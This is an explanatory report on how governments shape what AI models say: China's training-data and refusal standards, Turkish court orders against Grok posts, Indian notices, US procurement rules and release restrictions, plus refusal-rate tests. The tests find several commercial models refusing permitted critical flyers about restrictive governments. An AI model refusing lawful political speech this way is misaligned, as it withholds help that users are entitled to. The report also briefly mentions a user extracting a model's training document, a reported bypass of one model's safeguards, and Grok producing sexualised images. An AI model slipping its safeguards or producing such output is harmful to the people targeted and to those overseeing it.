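# Disclosing government influence on AI outputs: lessons from platform transparency reporting

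## What is government influence on an AI model's answers, and what would disclosing it involve?

Government influence on an AI model's answers means any act by a state body, binding or informal, that leads a developer to change what its model says or refuses to say. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a paper from the Oversight Board, the independent panel that rules on Meta's content decisions, gives an example. People in Brisbane want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia, and one of them asks a chatbot for a flyer. Australian law permits the flyer, but the model refuses, perhaps saying only "I can't help with that". The example is based on a test in which ten commercial models refused to write criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as criticism of freer ones.

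Several things could produce that refusal. The developer may have trained the model to respect a foreign law against insulting heads of state. It may have its own rule against political campaign material. An official may have asked for the restriction. Or nobody may have decided anything, and the model learned from text in which criticism of that government is rare or comes with warnings that it is illegal. The protester sees the same sentence in every case. Asking the model why it refused doesn't settle the matter, because models produce confident explanations that may not match the real cause. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause either. *An Export We Don't Want*, by Board member Nicolas Suzor, allows that inadequate due diligence could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

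The cause of a refusal matters because the remedies differ. A company can drop a bad rule of its own or rebalance its training text, but if a government is behind the refusal, the public needs to know that before it can object. Social media and search companies already publish counts of government demands to remove content. To decide whether AI developers should do something similar, it helps to know at which stages of making a model a government could intervene.

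### Where a model's behaviour comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI development into stages, though these overlap in practice and different companies sometimes handle different stages.

Building a model starts with choosing its training text. Developers and the data workers they hire collect material from across the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out what they consider harmful. They can only choose from what other people have published, so anyone who publishes on a large scale, including a state, also has some influence over the training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), an account of how one multilingual model was developed, openly describes the team's use of special filtering for Russian-language web pages. The team's reason was that Russian law suppresses alternatives to the state's view on subjects such as LGBT rights.

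In pre-training, the model learns from that text by processing billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but no settled way of answering. Only the company that runs the training can alter this stage, and the expense discourages it from doing so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

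Post-training then teaches the base model to behave as its developer wants. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others, often based on people's ratings. If the developer instructed raters to mark down jokes about a king, the model would learn to avoid such jokes, but users would find no written trace of the instruction in the model. The developer controls the examples and the instructions. If it releases the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for download, anyone with enough computing power can also train the model further.

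Some developers set out what post-training should aim for in what can be called a behaviour document. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says that dozens of people have contributed text, that anyone at the company may propose a change, and that staff from legal, policy and global affairs give input before a cross-functional group approves it. Anthropic's equivalent for its model Claude is *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. It says that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour and that Anthropic's more specific guidelines may reflect legal constraints. No government writes either document, but OpenAI staff who deal with law and governments can help shape the Model Spec, and a government's wishes could influence it through them without anyone issuing an order.

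The finished model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it processes before the user's question. The developer writes one for its own chatbot, and a business that builds a product on the model writes another. A new system prompt takes effect at once, without training. A behaviour document, by contrast, can shape the model through training. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how one such document came to light by accident in late 2025, when a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the text in training, and in January 2026 it published the full constitution, which is more than ten times as long as the published system prompt. Until then, users had no official copy of the text that had shaped the model.

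The last stage is the output filter, a separate program that checks questions or answers and blocks some of them. Both the developer and the cloud company that hosts the model can run one. The Oversight Board switched off the filters that Google and Microsoft offer on their hosting services to observe the models' own refusals.

Training-time influence is government influence on a model's training text, goals or feedback, and it becomes part of the model. Deployment-time influence affects the finished model's instructions, its filters or the countries where the company offers it. The difference matters because one model may power a bank's customer service tool, a coding assistant and a writing app. A restriction inside the model can carry over to all of these products, while a filter applies to only one. The Oversight Board also warns that the firms building the products may find a restriction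 inside the model much harder to override.

### What governments do

The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, launched in October 2025, sorts these interventions into a grid of five types and three layers of the industry. The initiative is a forum where technology companies, civil-society groups, investors and academics work on free expression and privacy. The examples below come from the brief.

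| Type | Infrastructure (chips, data centres) | Development (data, training, testing) | Deployment (AI in use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard governance: binding laws, rules and court orders | Export controls on advanced AI chips | China's rule that training data must embed "core socialist values" | Security self-assessments that developers in China must file before release |
| Soft governance: non-binding standards and principles | Britain's AI Growth Zones | Australia's AI Ethics Principles | The US risk management framework for AI |
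| Investment: public money, or private money that the state steers | India's programme for a home-grown AI chip | State support for national models, as in Germany | Singapore's grants to firms piloting generative AI |
| Procurement and use: the state as customer | Local-content rules for state purchases in China and Russia | Canada's impact assessments for automated federal decisions | The US order of July 2025 against "woke AI" in government |
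| Informal influence: pressure and persuasion without an order | Singapore's expectation that firms consider other countries' export controls | Voluntary safety commitments that the Biden administration secured | A Missouri attorney general's threat to investigate AI companies |

The grid covers more than the problem of the flyer. A chip subsidy, for example, affects who can build a model but has at most a remote effect on the model's answers about a king. Many of the entries may also do good. The Global Network Initiative counts mandatory human-rights assessments and privacy laws among the interventions that protect people. The grid is useful because it shows how little of this activity takes the form of an order to a company. The interventions in the bottom row are the hardest to observe, and the brief describes them as often less transparent. They include what Americans call jawboning,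 in which officials persuade or threaten without issuing a binding order.

The columns can overlap. The "woke AI" order sits under deployment because it requires the systems that federal agencies buy to be free from "top-down ideological bias". A developer that wanted the contracts could comply by writing a special system prompt for its government customers or by retraining the model that everybody uses. Only retraining would change the answers that other users get, including those outside the United States.

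### Requests, and influence without a request

Three kinds of government request reach technology companies, and a disclosure scheme has to keep them apart.

A user-data request seeks information about a person. The Global Network Initiative notes that police in the United States and Britain have already demanded chatbot logs. Such a demand can seriously harm the user's privacy, but it does not change the model's answers.

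In a content-restriction request, a government asks a company to remove, block or withhold particular content. For example, London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a drill music video on Instagram, and Meta took it down. These requests concern an identifiable item, and the person who posted it may notice that it is gone.

A behaviour request is a demand or suggestion that a model should, or should not, give certain answers. The Missouri attorney general's threat was one, since it concerned alleged political bias in AI systems. The letter that members of Congress sent to Elon Musk's company xAI about antisemitic and violent posts by its chatbot, Grok, was arguably another. Such a request can apply to answers the model has not yet given, and since it removes nobody's post, nobody is in a position to complain.

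Even a perfect record of all three would leave out influence that nobody requested. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for writing that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found long passages matching such writing in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a developer that blocked state outlets by web address would have missed most of them.

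The team then tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pre-training of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with little Chinese in its training data, on articles that the state had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on similar events had a weaker effect. Waight and colleagues treat none of their studies as decisive on its own, and they believe the influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional. Models may be more exposed to state media in small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of state-media articles, puts state media at 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur.

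None of this required an official to contact a developer. A company whose model was trained on censored news coverage could truthfully report that it had received no government requests.

Some cases are borderline. *TildeOpen LLM* justifies filtering its training data by citing VIGINUM, a French government agency that in 2024 exposed a network of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda. Read literally, the definition of government influence covers this case, but a company that tried to report every such case would have to list every official paper that influenced its engineers. A company may also restrict answers because it fears liability, before any official has contacted it. Requests are the only part of government influence that a company can log and count.

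### The human-rights standard and the proposal

The standard in this debate comes from international law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A state may limit that freedom only under certain conditions, which the Global Network Initiative sets out as a three-part test. First, the restriction must rest on a public law precise enough for people to follow. Second, it must serve a purpose listed in the treaty, such as national security, public health or protecting the reputations of others. Third, it must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would achieve that purpose. The Oversight Board interprets the treaty as prohibiting laws that punish criticism of the government. Jawboning tends to have difficulty meeting the first condition because there may be no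 public law behind it.

The treaty binds states, and a private company that declines to write political flyers for anyone does not breach it. However, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights give companies a responsibility to respect rights. Under Principle 23, a company that faces conflicting requirements should "seek ways to honor" internationally recognised rights. This does not require it to break local law, and disclosing a restriction seems a modest way to comply. Principle 19 extends the responsibility to harms that a company is directly linked to through a business relationship. The Oversight Board argues that a model developer's responsibility covers the products clients build on its model, and that the developer should help those clients understand when government pressure has influenced a response.

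In July 2026 the Oversight Board proposed that AI companies publicly disclose and explain their responses to government requests that affect a model's output. The disclosures would cover training, fine-tuning, pre-release review and the period after release. The Board also asked companies to publish policies for handling demands that conflict with human-rights law, and to tell users when a legal restriction, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer, naming the jurisdiction and the restriction.

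Disclosure would therefore take two forms, a transparency report and a user notice. The report would be published periodically and cover the requests a company received and what it did about them. The notice would reach the protester in Brisbane along with the refusal. Both depend on the company knowing that a government was involved. The Oversight Board asks companies to look for restrictions that a model has picked up from its training text, with human-rights checks at every stage from the choice of data onwards, and to report and correct what they find.

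## By what routes do governments change what AI models say?

The documented cases range from binding national rules to a minister's post on social media. Some affected how a model was trained, while others only hid a few of its answers in one country. In several cases, the dispute was public, but nobody outside the company knows what it changed.

### China's content rules

Of all the cases, China's rules reach furthest into how a model is made. The binding rules are the Interim Measures of 2023, and technical standards supply the detail. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of the requirements as a supporting document that makes the Measures more specific and practical. The current version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence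 Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and supports their official filing and registration.

The standard lists 31 risks in training data and answers. The first group, violations of the "socialist core values", includes inciting people to subvert state power, undermining national unity and harming the national image, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A Western developer's own content policy would cover many of the same risks. But one pass mark covers all 31, so a model's score does not show how much of its caution is political.

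The controls begin with the choice of training text. Before collecting from a website or dataset, a developer must sample it, and if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use that source. The developer samples again after collection and then filters everything that remains. Anyone who uses foreign data must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard gives no ratio.

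Post-training has its own rules. The people who label examples must learn the relevant laws and pass an assessment. For ordinary examples the developer checks a sample of each batch, but a reviewer must approve every example meant to make the answers safer. The standard also suggests tuning the model on a bank of risky test questions and then testing it again. The assessment has these pass marks:

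| What the assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
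| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The test with the 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, so a developer cannot pass it by filtering an unsuitable model's answers. A model that refuses everything political risks failing a separate test, because the questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". The surest way to pass both tests is to train the model to give acceptable answers, and an outsider who only counted refusals would miss the effect of that training.

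This route involves no government request that a company could log. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud business all helped draft the standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It is less certain how strictly officials apply it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published the English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, and its editors doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

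The public can read the standard, which the responsible committee posted online in June 2025, but not the questions. Each developer builds its own question banks and must update them at least once a month. The developer must also tell users about the service's limitations and summarize the model behind it, but the transparency clauses do not mention a list of subjects the model avoids.

### Turkish court orders against Grok

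Turkey has used the same legal tools against Grok, xAI's chatbot, that it uses against websites. This was possible because Grok replies publicly from an account on the social network X, so its answers are also posts with web addresses.

On 9 July 2025 a criminal court in Ankara ordered about 50 of these posts blocked. According to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), the authorities said that Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Such insults can carry up to four years in prison. The transport minister said Turkey would ban Grok altogether if necessary. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reported that X removed some of the posts and hid others only from users in Turkey.

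It is unclear whether the order also changed the model. Bianet traces the insults to a temporary loosening of Grok's filters on political topics, which xAI later reversed. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) quotes a statement from Grok's account that xAI was removing "inappropriate posts", had acted against hate speech and could "update the model" with users' help. The statement does not mention Turkey. Grok had also been praising Hitler around that time, so xAI had other reasons to tighten the controls. The court order, which covered 50 posts, came close in time to xAI's broader fixes to Grok, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

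Turkey had already blocked content from an AI tool before the July order, which Reuters reported as the country's first such ban. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* cites a later analysis by Expression Interrupted, a group that monitors press freedom, which found that a court had blocked four Grok posts in February 2025. The posts concerned a deputy minister's relative who had allegedly obtained a civil service job without sitting the required exam. The group counted four such cases up to August 2026, covering 12 posts in all and excluding the 50 posts of July 2025. Two of the cases date from 2026. In March a court blocked three posts about an academic appointment at a university named after the president, and in August a court blocked two posts about alleged fake diplomas.

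Unlike the July order, the later cases concern allegations of corruption and favouritism. The courts ordered the blocking under Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law, citing national security and public order. In September 2025 a court used the same article to order the blocking of Grok's entire account. X had not enforced that order when Bianet reported it, and still has not, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom. The order would have stopped Grok's public replies in Turkey but not the private chat window built into X.

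Much of this became public only because volunteers and campaigners track court decisions. The Freedom of Expression Association's *EngelliWeb Report* notes that the Turkish authorities have never published official figures on blocked websites. The February 2025 case could therefore easily have stayed unknown.

The orders against individual posts are content-restriction requests, since they concern answers Grok already gave. A user who asked the same question the next day might have received the same reply. The order against the whole account would also have hidden Grok's future public replies from users in Turkey, but it did not require xAI to change the model. The Stockholm Center for Freedom quotes the lawyer Faruk Çayır, who warns of a further step in which the authorities try to stop AI systems from responding to particular subjects at all. That would be a behaviour request, and it would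 leave no blocked post for a monitoring group to find.

### Complaints, advisories and notices in India

India's government has approached AI companies several times since 2024, sometimes more formally than others. The first dispute began when someone asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist. Nover's *A warning from India* reports that Gemini replied that some experts had described Modi's policies that way, and mentioned the ruling party's Hindu nationalism and its treatment of dissent and religious minorities. Outlook India's *Google Addresses Bias in AI Tool Gemini's Response to PM Modi Query* reports that journalists complained that Gemini had given no clear answer to similar questions about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister of state for information technology, said on X that the answer broke India's rules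 for online platforms and several provisions of criminal law.

Google told the press that it had "worked quickly to address this issue". The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's Unreliability On PM Modi Query* reports Chandrasekhar's later, fuller account, in which he said that the government had sent Google a notice and that the company had apologised and admitted that Gemini was unreliable. This is unusually good documentation of informal pressure, because it includes a named official, a particular answer and the company's confirmation that it acted. In its statement, however, Google did not say whether it added a filter, rewrote an instruction or retrained the model, or whether it would have corrected the uneven treatment of the three leaders without the minister's complaint.

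On 1 March 2024 the ministry went further and issued an advisory to the whole industry. It asked platforms to obtain the government's "explicit permission" before offering any "unreliable" AI model to Indian users, and to make sure that their systems showed no bias and did not threaten the integrity of elections. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, pointed out that the text cited no law allowing the government to demand prior approval, and that advisories have no statutory force. No law defined an "unreliable" model either, which made meaningful compliance almost impossible.

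Companies still had a reason to take it seriously. Indian law shields platforms from liability for what their users publish if the platforms follow the government's due-diligence rules. Chandrasekhar suggested that a company offering an undertested model could lose that protection, and that asking for permission would be a form of insurance. Sinha found no legal provision that would let the government offer this insurance either.

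After criticism from start-ups and others, the ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. According to *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), by the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, the ministry dropped the permission requirement and the duty to report back on compliance. It kept the passages on bias and elections. It also widened the duty to prevent unlawful content, which now covers all Indian law instead of only certain platform rules. Unlawful content includes anything that threatens India's unity or its friendly relations with other states. The law firm considers the new text non-binding, and a cabinet minister had said the same of the earlier advisory. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) lists the eight platforms to which the ministry sent the new text, including Google for Gemini and Microsoft for OpenAI.

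No public evidence shows that any of the eight changed a model because of the advisory. A company that wanted to avoid trouble before the 2024 election could have made its chatbot more cautious about Indian politics without replying to the ministry.

A year later Grok's rude replies in Hindi attracted the ministry's attention. According to the Lokmat Times, Grok posted on 19 March 2025 that the Indian government had asked X that day about Grok's replies and training data. Grok is the only source for this, and a model's statement about its owner's dealings with a government is weak evidence. If true, it would be a rare case of officials asking about training. Unnamed officials told the news agency ANI that they were in talks with X to establish which law Grok might have broken, and that they had not sent a notice.

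The ministry did send one on 2 January 2026, after users had prompted Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Sinha, 2026) reports that it told X to stop the images at once, suspend the users responsible, and audit Grok's technical architecture, including how the system processes prompts, so that its safeguards would block such output. X had 72 hours to report what it had done, and later got two more days. The government found the reply short on detail, and Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* reports that officials asked again how X planned to prevent misuse. X then deleted accounts and images, and officials told an Indian newspaper that the company had "accepted its mistake".

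Few people would object to the purpose of that notice, and several other governments acted on the same images. The notice matters for disclosure because it combined demands to remove existing material with a demand to change how the system responds in future. If X counted only the posts it removed, its figures would omit the demand that affected the model.

### American procurement rules

A government can influence what AI models say by setting conditions on the models it buys, without ordering developers to change them. The United States did this on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be "truth-seeking", which means accurate and open about uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality condition, developers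 may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

So a vendor can keep a contested judgment by disclosing it. The White House told the budget office to let vendors meet this condition by disclosing the system prompt, the specifications or the test results, and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. On this point the American rule is much looser than the Chinese standard, under which a failing answer would still fail if the vendor disclosed it. But the order's opening section calls diversity, equity and inclusion "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, so a vendor can easily tell which judgments the government dislikes.

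The director of the budget office, Vought (2025), issued the detailed instructions on 11 December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Every new federal contract for a language model must include the two conditions, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the conditions there too. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

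At a minimum, agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the conditions. An agency that wants more assurance may ask about the following:

- steps in pre-training and post-training that affect how factual the answers are
- system prompts, and the types of output that filters restrict
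- tests for political bias, with their methods and results
- any training that took place outside the United States, and in which country
- any changes made to comply with regulation by a government other than the US federal government

The last item is almost exactly what the Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish, and it covers changes to the model itself. Its inclusion shows that at least one government thinks vendors can provide this information. But the vendor gives the information to the agency, and the guidance does not require either of them to publish it. The item also excludes the US government's own influence, including through these contract terms.

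Agencies should make the conditions a basis for payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's critical analysis of the order, points out that the vendor may then have to bear the cost of taking the model out of service. This risk gives vendors a financial reason to be cautious well before any official complains about an answer.

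The rules were still developing in 2026. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on enforcing them in its own purchases. The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, proposed a standard contract clause for language models in March and rewrote much of it after industry objected, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, the date of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

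It is unknown how much any of this has changed a model. Vought's list of useful controls includes instructions that a customer can add to the model's system prompt, so a vendor could comply without retraining the model that everybody uses. Users outside government cannot tell whether a company took this route.

### A national version of ChatGPT

A government may also want a version of a model for its own country. News reports have described work by OpenAI on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. Such a project is not in itself evidence of political restrictions, since it could improve the model's Arabic or its knowledge of local services without changing which opinions it will discuss. The important facts would be whether anyone in the government asked for limits on particular subjects, and whether OpenAI put those limits in a system prompt, a filter or further training.

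If an agreement of this kind did contain limits, they would be terms between a supplier and a customer. A company could then truthfully say it had received no government demand, even though a government had helped decide what the model would say.

### Requests about release

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but, at the US government's request, initially limited access to a small group of trusted partners. The company had shown officials what the models could do before the launch, and it told them who the partners were. dpa's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI expected to release the models generally within weeks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request* reports that the request came soon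 after a 2 June executive order set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to their models.

This request concerned availability, meaning who could use GPT-5.6 and when. OpenAI's announcement contains no sign that officials asked for different answers. People without access could still use an older model, which the request did not affect. A delay can harm people who need the better model, but it does not mislead them about the world, and they know they lack access to it.

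Two weeks earlier, on 12 June, the government had given Anthropic a stricter order, directing it under export-control rules to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to dpa, Anthropic said that it had to cut off everyone at short notice as a result. This order also concerned availability, but the reason for it shows how a request about release can become a request to change a model's answers. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic understood the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. If officials make release conditional on closing such a gap, the developer has to change what the model refuses to do.

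Both companies told the public themselves. They would have struggled to stay silent, because customers notice when a new model is unavailable or an existing one disappears. A company that quietly changes a model's answers faces no such pressure, so their openness in June 2026 is a poor guide to how companies would handle a request about content.

### Which cases a count of formal requests would have captured

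Platform transparency reports mostly count formal demands to remove or hide identifiable items. Of the cases above, only the Turkish orders fit that format well. X could record the July 2025 decision as one court order covering 50 posts, and the September order as one it did not carry out. Neither entry would show whether xAI had also altered Grok. The Indian notices would fit in part, while the Chinese and American rules, which probably affect the most answers, would not appear. Anyone can already read those rules, but the public has no account of what each company did to comply with them.

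| Case | Form | Stage it reached | How the public learned | In a count of formal requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's standard, in force since November 2025 | National rules and a supporting standard | Training data, post-training, testing and filters | Official publication | No, it is a general rule |
| Turkey: about 50 Grok posts in July 2025, and 12 others | Court orders | Published answers; any change to the model is unknown | Prosecutors, the press and monitoring groups | Yes |
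| Turkey: Grok's whole account, September 2025 | Court order | None, as X did not enforce it | A monitoring group | Yes, as an order not carried out |
| India: Gemini's answer about Modi, 2024 | Minister's public complaint, then a notice | Unknown | The minister and Google | Only the notice, if Google counted it |
| India: advisories of March 2024 | Non-binding advice to platforms | Release and deployment; any effect on models is unknown | Press and law firms | Probably not, as they named no content |
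| India: talks about Grok, March 2025 | Informal talks | Unknown | Unnamed officials, and Grok itself | No |
| India: Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Formal notice | Posts and accounts; X was also to audit the system | Press | The removals, but not the audit |
| United States: "woke AI" rules, 2025 | Contract conditions | Training or system prompt, as the vendor chooses | Official publication | No |
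| United Arab Emirates: national ChatGPT | Reported project | Not established | Press | No, if its limits were contract terms |
| United States: GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Request to limit release | Availability | OpenAI | No, as it concerned no content |
| United States: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Export-control directive | Availability | Anthropic | No, as it concerned no content |

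## Can outside tests show that a government shaped a model's answers?

A court order leaves a document behind, but a change in training may be visible outside the company only in the model's answers. Outsiders can study those answers by making the same request about different governments, asking the same question in different languages, or comparing a model before and after post-training. Researchers have tried all three and found some very large differences. Working out what caused a difference is much harder, and connecting the cause to a government is harder still.

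### Refusals to criticise governments

In March 2026 the Oversight Board put seven prompts to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two prompts asked for critical material in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. The last two asked for an argument that violence against the authorities was justified and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

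The prompts covered five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that either have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the United States). The targets in each jurisdiction were a high office, a named person, an institution and the government in general. The Board repeated every prompt five times, but technical failures reduced the expected 14,000 answers to 13,524. It sent the prompts in English from an internet address in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied. It counted evasions as refusals, including "critical" flyers that praised their target.

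| Type of prompt | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% | 8.63 (2.75 to 27.10) |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% | 0.88 (0.43 to 1.80) |
| Violent material | 94% | 92% | 1.25 (0.94 to 1.64) |

Only the difference for critical material is statistically significant. The odds ratio compares the odds of a refusal in the two groups, and a value of 1 would mean no difference. The raw percentages for critical material give a ratio of about 3.2. The Board's figure is higher because its statistical model adjusts for the large differences between AI models, jurisdictions and targets. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be anywhere from moderate to very large.

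When the models gave an opinion, they were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments than permissive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, but 133 of the 232 answers that did so mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive jurisdictions. The wording of the flyer prompt may have encouraged this caution. It began "There is a protest in" and then named the jurisdiction, which could reasonably imply that the user was about to hand out flyers in Bangkok or Riyadh. A user who said they were protesting in Brisbane might get a different answer. The limerick prompt mentioned no protest, and most models refused it less often than the flyer prompt.

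The averages also hide large differences between models. The Board gives these refusal rates for critical material:

| Model | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google faces the same governments with both Gemini models, yet one refused almost a third of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions and the other refused none. Differences in how Google trained the two models explain this more easily than a government demand on the whole company would.

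Local law is also an imperfect predictor of refusals. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting President Erdoğan, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced a flyer against him all five times. Both refused all five requests for a flyer against King Sihamoni of Cambodia. Taiwan protects political speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. The Board's table of Taiwan figures contradicts its text for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, apparently because some rows are mislabeled, but the row for Claude Sonnet 4 matches the text. China's claim to Taiwan may be part of the reason for the refusals, whether through pressure on companies, the training text or a general caution about disputed territory.

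The Board could not identify the causes of these patterns. It suggests that weak associations in the training text might explain some of the differences, and that the more consistent behaviour more likely comes from post-training.

### How many answers a test needs

Models vary their answers, so two refusal rates can differ by chance. Before running a test, a researcher can calculate how many answers it needs. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when there is no real difference (5% significance), and should detect a real difference 80% of the time (80% power). If *a* and *b* are the two refusal rates and *m* is their average, the number of independent answers needed in each group is

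n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a rise from 14% to 34%, the average is 24%. The two terms in the bracket are about 1.18 and 0.49, their sum squared is about 2.8, and dividing by 0.2² gives about 71 answers per group. For a rise from 1% to 3%, the same formula gives about 770. The gap is a tenth as wide, which alone would multiply the number of answers by 100. But refusal counts vary less when refusals are rare, which cancels most of that increase.

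The second case is realistic. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found refusal rates on ordinary Wikipedia topics ranging from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. If a government's influence tripled a refusal rate of 1%, a tester asking 100 questions per country would probably miss the increase.

The formula assumes independent answers, but repeated answers to one prompt are far from independent. For nine of the ten named leaders in the Board's study, Llama 4 Maverick either produced the flyer all five times or refused all five times, so the four answers after the first added almost no information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of repetitions and r measures how strongly they agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). With five repetitions and an r of 0.8, the divisor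 is 4.2.

Each model in the Board's study could give 200 answers about critical material in each group of jurisdictions, but from only 40 different prompts. With an r of 0.8, those 200 answers carry about as much information as 48 independent ones, fewer than the 71 needed. Prompts about the same country also tend to get similar treatment, and each group had only five countries. The Board's statistical model accounts for this grouping, which helps explain why its interval is so wide despite the thousands of answers collected. A follow-up study would gain more from adding countries and differently worded requests than from repeating the same prompts more times.

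Testing more countries produces more false alarms. Someone who tests 40 countries separately at the 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms even if the model treats every country alike.

### Answers that change with the language

The Board used only English, but comparing a model's answers across languages can also provide evidence of government influence. Where a state controls most of the media in a language, much of a model's training text in that language will be state-approved. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) use the term "censorship bias" for the effect of training on text that remains after censorship. This bias should be stronger in that language than in English, even within the same model.

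Waight and colleagues tested this idea in six linked studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026:

1. They found the 3.1 million matching documents described earlier by looking for five-word sequences that also occur in Chinese state-coordinated media. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share of matches reached 24%.
2. Companies keep the training text of commercial models secret, so the team gave these models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed them 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as phrases from the general web. This suggests that they had met the phrases repeatedly in training.
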